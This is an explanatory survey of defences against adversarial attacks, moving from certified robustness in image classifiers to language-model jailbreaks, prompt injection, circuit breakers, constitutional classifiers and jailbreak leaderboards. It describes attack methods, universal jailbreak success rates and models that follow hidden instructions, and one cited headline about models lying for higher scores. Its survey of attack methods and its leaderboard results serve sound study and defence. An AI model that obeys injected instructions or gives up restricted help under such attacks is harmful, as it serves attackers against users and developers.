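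Deterministic proofs can fail too, because computers carry them out with rounded numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a check of GloRo, a certified defence that estimates each layer's constant by repeated multiplication. The estimate approaches the true constant from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. GloRo certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if this figure were correct. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues train their networks in low precision, so the validity of their certificates depends on the arithmetic as well as the theorem.

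### Changes outside the certified set

A norm is a poor description of how real attackers and cameras change an image. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 out of 255 makes little difference to a person, but the change has an l2 length of about 2.2, more than any CIFAR-10 radius in the table. Changing a 5-by-5-pixel patch can give a length as high as 8.7. The classifier may handle both changes correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

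Designers can prove guarantees for other kinds of change if they define a suitable distance. Brau and colleagues describe Abad Rocamora and colleagues' Lipschitz certificate for text, which measures distance by the number of edits. But each proof holds only for the distance it uses, which the defender has to choose before knowing what the attacker will change.

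## The same three interventions in language models

Proofs of robustness for images assume that the right answer stays the same within a certain distance of the original image. Text has no such distance, because changing one word can reverse a request's meaning, and rewriting the whole request may preserve it. Developers of language models still train on attacks, change the network and attach other models, but they cannot measure the results against a fixed perturbation budget.

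Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has trained the model not to give, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for the user.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one by a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker can raise a pixel from 120 to 122 but can't change the token "cat" by a similarly small amount. A gradient attack therefore has to compute a change to the embeddings and then find real tokens close to the result, and this substitution may lose the effect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider such attacks still unreliable for language models and generally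 recommend methods that work on the text itself.

A jailbreak also doesn't have to resemble any harmless original, so there is no equivalent of robust accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr's conversion of detectors into classifiers doesn't apply either, because it relies on a distance between inputs. Evaluators instead report how often a particular set of attacks succeeds, or how much effort it takes to find a successful attack.

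Whether an attack on a language model has succeeded is a matter of judgement, because people can disagree about whether an answer gives real help with a weapon, while anyone can check whether a classifier has called a cat a dog. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model compare each answer with a list of points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. They found that long answers full of loosely related technical detail could score well, and they believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

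In language models, the distinction between complete defences and detectors also depends on the attack. A detector that blocks a harmful request is a complete defence, because refusal is the right response. For a prompt injection, the right response is to finish the user's task and ignore the instructions hidden in a document, so a detector that rejects the document stops the attack but leaves the task undone.

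### Training on attack prompts and on embeddings

Ordinary refusal training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Adversarial training adds attack prompts. The developer searches for a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the current model, trains the model to refuse that prompt, and repeats. This is the min-max objective with a text search in place of PGD.

R2D2, a version of the small open model Mistral 7B, was trained this way against GCG, a gradient-based attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared R2D2 with a version with only refusal training and with their own method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The first five rows give the share of harmful requests that each version answered.

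| Test | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR, an attack that uses another language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

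Adversarial training worked very well against the attack used in training and hardly at all against PAIR. Image classifiers have the same problem with attacks outside the trained budget. R2D2's loss of quality also resembles the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers, although R2D2 had less training of other kinds, which may explain part of the loss.

Searching for attack prompts is slow, so a developer can perturb the embeddings instead. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them within an ordinary norm budget, but the perturbed inputs no longer correspond to any text. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (0.2, 0.5) and the nearest other token is at (0.9, 0.1), a distance of 0.81. Training with an l2 budget of 0.1 covers points within 0.1 of "cat" but no other token, so it gives no guarantee for a prompt with different words. The developer has to hope that the added stability carries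 over to real prompts. A related method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the activations of inner layers.

Zou and colleagues call attacks on the embeddings an unrealistically strong test. This is true when attackers can only send the model text, but someone who has downloaded the weights can feed it any embeddings they like.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues train the model's internal representations, the numbers its inner layers compute, so that the model cannot easily continue a harmful answer it has begun. They reason that because many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, disrupting the answer should be easier than anticipating every prompt.

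They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train small added matrices, called adapters, in a second copy. The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and, for some models, correct refusals. For representations r in the original and r′ in the trained copy, the two losses are

harmful text: max(0, cos(r, r′))

ordinary text: ‖r − r′‖₂

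The first loss falls to zero when the new representation is at right angles to the old one. If r is (3, 4), for example, the loss is zero at r′ = (4, −3), since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The second loss keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

Some models refuse so reliably that a harmful request never produces the representations the training is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the harmful training data and kept only the answers.

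Circuit breakers are hard to assign to one of the three families. Nasr and colleagues group them with defences that train on existing attacks, while Zou and colleagues present them as an alternative to adversarial training. Under Akhtar and Mian's rule, they are better classed as a modified network. The loss acts on inner layers, the adapters change what the network computes, and the training text consists mainly of harmful answers rather than prompts found by attacking the current model. Although the original weights stay frozen, circuit breakers are not an add-on, because the deployed model no longer gives the original outputs.

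On Meta's Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average share of harmful requests answered from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of conversation quality. However, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, with methods adapted to each, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

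### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Most of the public evidence on add-ons comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Sharma and colleagues' system adds two classifiers to a model without changing the model. One checks the user's prompt before the model answers. The other scores the answer for harm as the model generates it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

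Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and the developers vary them by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known attack techniques. The classifiers train on these examples, so the add-on also depends on modified training data.

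The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cannot resume an answer it has stopped, so the later part of training replaces each token's score with the highest score so far. Scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, which trains the classifier to avoid brief false alarms.

The first prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

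Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. The success rate of a fixed set of synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons fell from 86% to 4.4%.

Human attackers did better than the fixed set. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions. The system held for the first five days. In the final two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants which answers were good enough, feedback a real attacker would not have, and that the classifiers were not updated during the test.

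The software developer Simon Willison objected that looking only for universal jailbreaks hides partial failures. The prototype's results support his objection, since nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. Someone who needs help with only one step would not need a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper system with two stages

An answer can look harmless without its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This used 50% more compute, so the paper adds a first stage that needs little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute but does not itself cause a refusal.

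In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed in its inner layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

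If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a combined score of 0.65. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads the inner layers without changing them, so the system is still an add-on.

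The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Refusals on ordinary traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
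| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their table gives 0.073% for the older design. At 0.05%, a million exchanges would produce 500 refusals, and because real attacks are rare, many of these could be false alarms.

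The gain in robustness is uncertain because the counts are low. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants had not found one for the version with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

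### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Anthropic ran these tests on its own safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested four developers' models with the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from public sources, in 1,500 ways. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

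The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. Running every combination on all of them would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining ones on 24 other requests per domain, with the same threshold.
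3. They ran the survivors on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The lower limit of $14,200 in the table comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
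| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Zero successes in 1,000 random draws means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt to the model's responses because they cost too much to run on this scale, but note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore a minimum test, much like AutoAttack for image classifiers. The costs are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

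A response counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the graders wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If the misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67% and would not count as universal. The misses cannot be perfectly even, because the chosen combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3. The same combinations produced none for Grok 4.5, but the graders may have missed some, so this result is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

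All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark with more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, avoids this problem by pairing each prompt with a harmless request and scoring unnecessary refusals separately.

### Hidden instructions and repeated attempts

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan, whose founders include members of the circuit-breaker team, published measurements of prompt injection, which FAR.AI's test does not cover. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so in 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

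Even the best figure, 2.3% within 15 attacks, would rise to about 21% within 150 if every attack had the same independent chance of success. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It also does private evaluations for AI developers. It built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst at resisting hidden instructions.

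### Whether a higher cost counts as robustness

The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are still imperfect, but Timm and colleagues report that they have proved much more robust than those of the same developers' earlier models. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, in which classifiers on inputs, outputs and the model's reasoning back up its own training. They tested the models only from outside, so they could not measure what each layer contributed. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, was until recently pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

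Sharma and colleagues measured the layers separately, on a sample of their participants' prompts. The attack success rate was 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. They also argue that partial protection is worth having because building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker gets a detailed answer to 60% of questions, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6%. They call this model illustrative, since it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard.

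The opposing argument is that making attacks harder only delays a determined attacker. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the British government's institute tested 22 anonymised models in 1.8 million attempts and found a way to jailbreak every one. Layers of defence do not multiply each other's protection against someone who attacks them all together, just as a single perturbation could fool both an image classifier and its detector. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, so others can use it without repeating the search.

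FAR.AI accepts part of this argument. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and warns that if one model refuses an attacker, they will probably try another.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. These systems are not robust in the sense used for image classifiers, where one successful attack within the budget counts as a failure. But the operator of a hosted model can watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers when someone finds a jailbreak. If the operator responds quickly, making attackers search for 30 hours instead of a few minutes prevents a good deal of misuse. A developer who publishes the weights loses this advantage, since anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the classifiers out.
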